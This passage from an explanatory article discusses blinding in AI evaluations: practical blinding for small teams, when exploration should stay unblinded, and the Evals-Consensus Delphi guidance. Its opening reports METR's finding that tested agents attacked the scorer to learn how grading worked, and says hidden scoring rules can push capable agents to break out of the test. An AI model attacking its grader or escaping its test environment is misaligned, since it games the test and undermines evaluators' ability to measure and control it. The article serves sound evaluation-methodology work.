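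METR also concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. If so, a secret scoring rule can give a capable agent a reason to break out. A laboratory that hides tasks, answer keys or grading rules would have to keep them on machines the agents can't reach, which adds work to every hidden test.

### Small teams

A team of two often can't spare someone to hold the blinding key, as a large collaboration can, and its members may have written the code, run the tests and seen the early scores themselves. But blinding can be simple. Dunnington did it by having a machinist cut an angle only approximately.

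In an invented example, two researchers compare five AI models on 300 tasks. One writes a short program that replaces the models' names with codes, shuffled separately for each task, as suggested earlier for PREP-Eval. They settle the analysis rules while the names are hidden, save a dated copy of the rules, and rerun the analysis with the real names. This might take an afternoon. The method relies on their good faith, as those at KTeV and DESI did, because either researcher could open the file with the codes.

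A small team is more likely to miss mistakes in the blinding itself, like those in the software behind the Big Dog, because no one else is there to notice them. The two researchers should first run their program on invented scores with a known winner and check that it gives the right answer after decoding.

They should also ask whether blinding is the best use of their time. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Blinding does not solve that problem. Two researchers with a spare week who have tested only one prompt and one harness would probably learn more by trying others than by blinding their analysis. Blinding is more useful if they have already tried many prompts and are about to choose one to report.

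### When to leave exploration open

A team that doesn't yet know what it is looking for should see everything. Someone studying a new kind of misbehaviour in AI models has to read transcripts with the names, dates and outcomes visible, because any of them may be a clue. To work blind at that stage, she would have to set the analysis rules before anyone had described the phenomenon. Once she has a definition, she can test it blind on new transcripts, as the Higgs physicists blinded their later data after seeing a bump in the earlier data.

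Blinding also adds little when nobody will act on a result or when other people can easily check it. A developer checking whether last night's training crashed has no reason to hide the score. Anyone can repeat a test of a released model on public questions, so a biased result is unlikely to last. But outsiders usually can't repeat a company's test of an unreleased model, and the company may decide whether to release it within days. The case for blinding an AI evaluation is strongest for these tests, though they also have the tightest schedules.

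### What evaluators have agreed on

AI evaluators have begun to write common rules for their work. The newsletter issue *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) introduced Evals-Consensus, an initiative that draws on people from government policy, universities, industry and evaluation practice. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the others'. The newsletter describes the initiative as in effect a pre-registered protocol, so its organisers have themselves committed to planning in advance.

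By June the initiative had published its first guidance, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). The guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Organisations and individuals from around the world signed a statement supporting it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a systematic review of evaluation practices that also feeds into a Delphi exercise on standards. Its reviewers worked in pairs at every step because much of the process depended on judgement, and a single reader could have biased it.

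Evaluators seem to agree less on the practices closest to blinding. According to a Digg discussion of a 2026 consensus exercise, probably Evals-Consensus, advance analysis plans and held-out splits remained contested. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't show why evaluators disagreed, but the time and data these practices require would be reason enough. A team with less than a week may not have time to write a detailed plan, and a team with 300 tasks may not want to hold out 100 of them.

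Held-out tasks also make it harder to publish detailed results. The June newsletter argues that the field needs developers and researchers to release their results question by question so that others can reuse them. Reuse matters more each year as agent evaluations become more expensive. But once a team publishes its questions and the models' answers, developers can train on them, and the set no longer works as a hidden test. A team could delay publication until it retires the tasks, though other researchers would have to wait until then to check its work.
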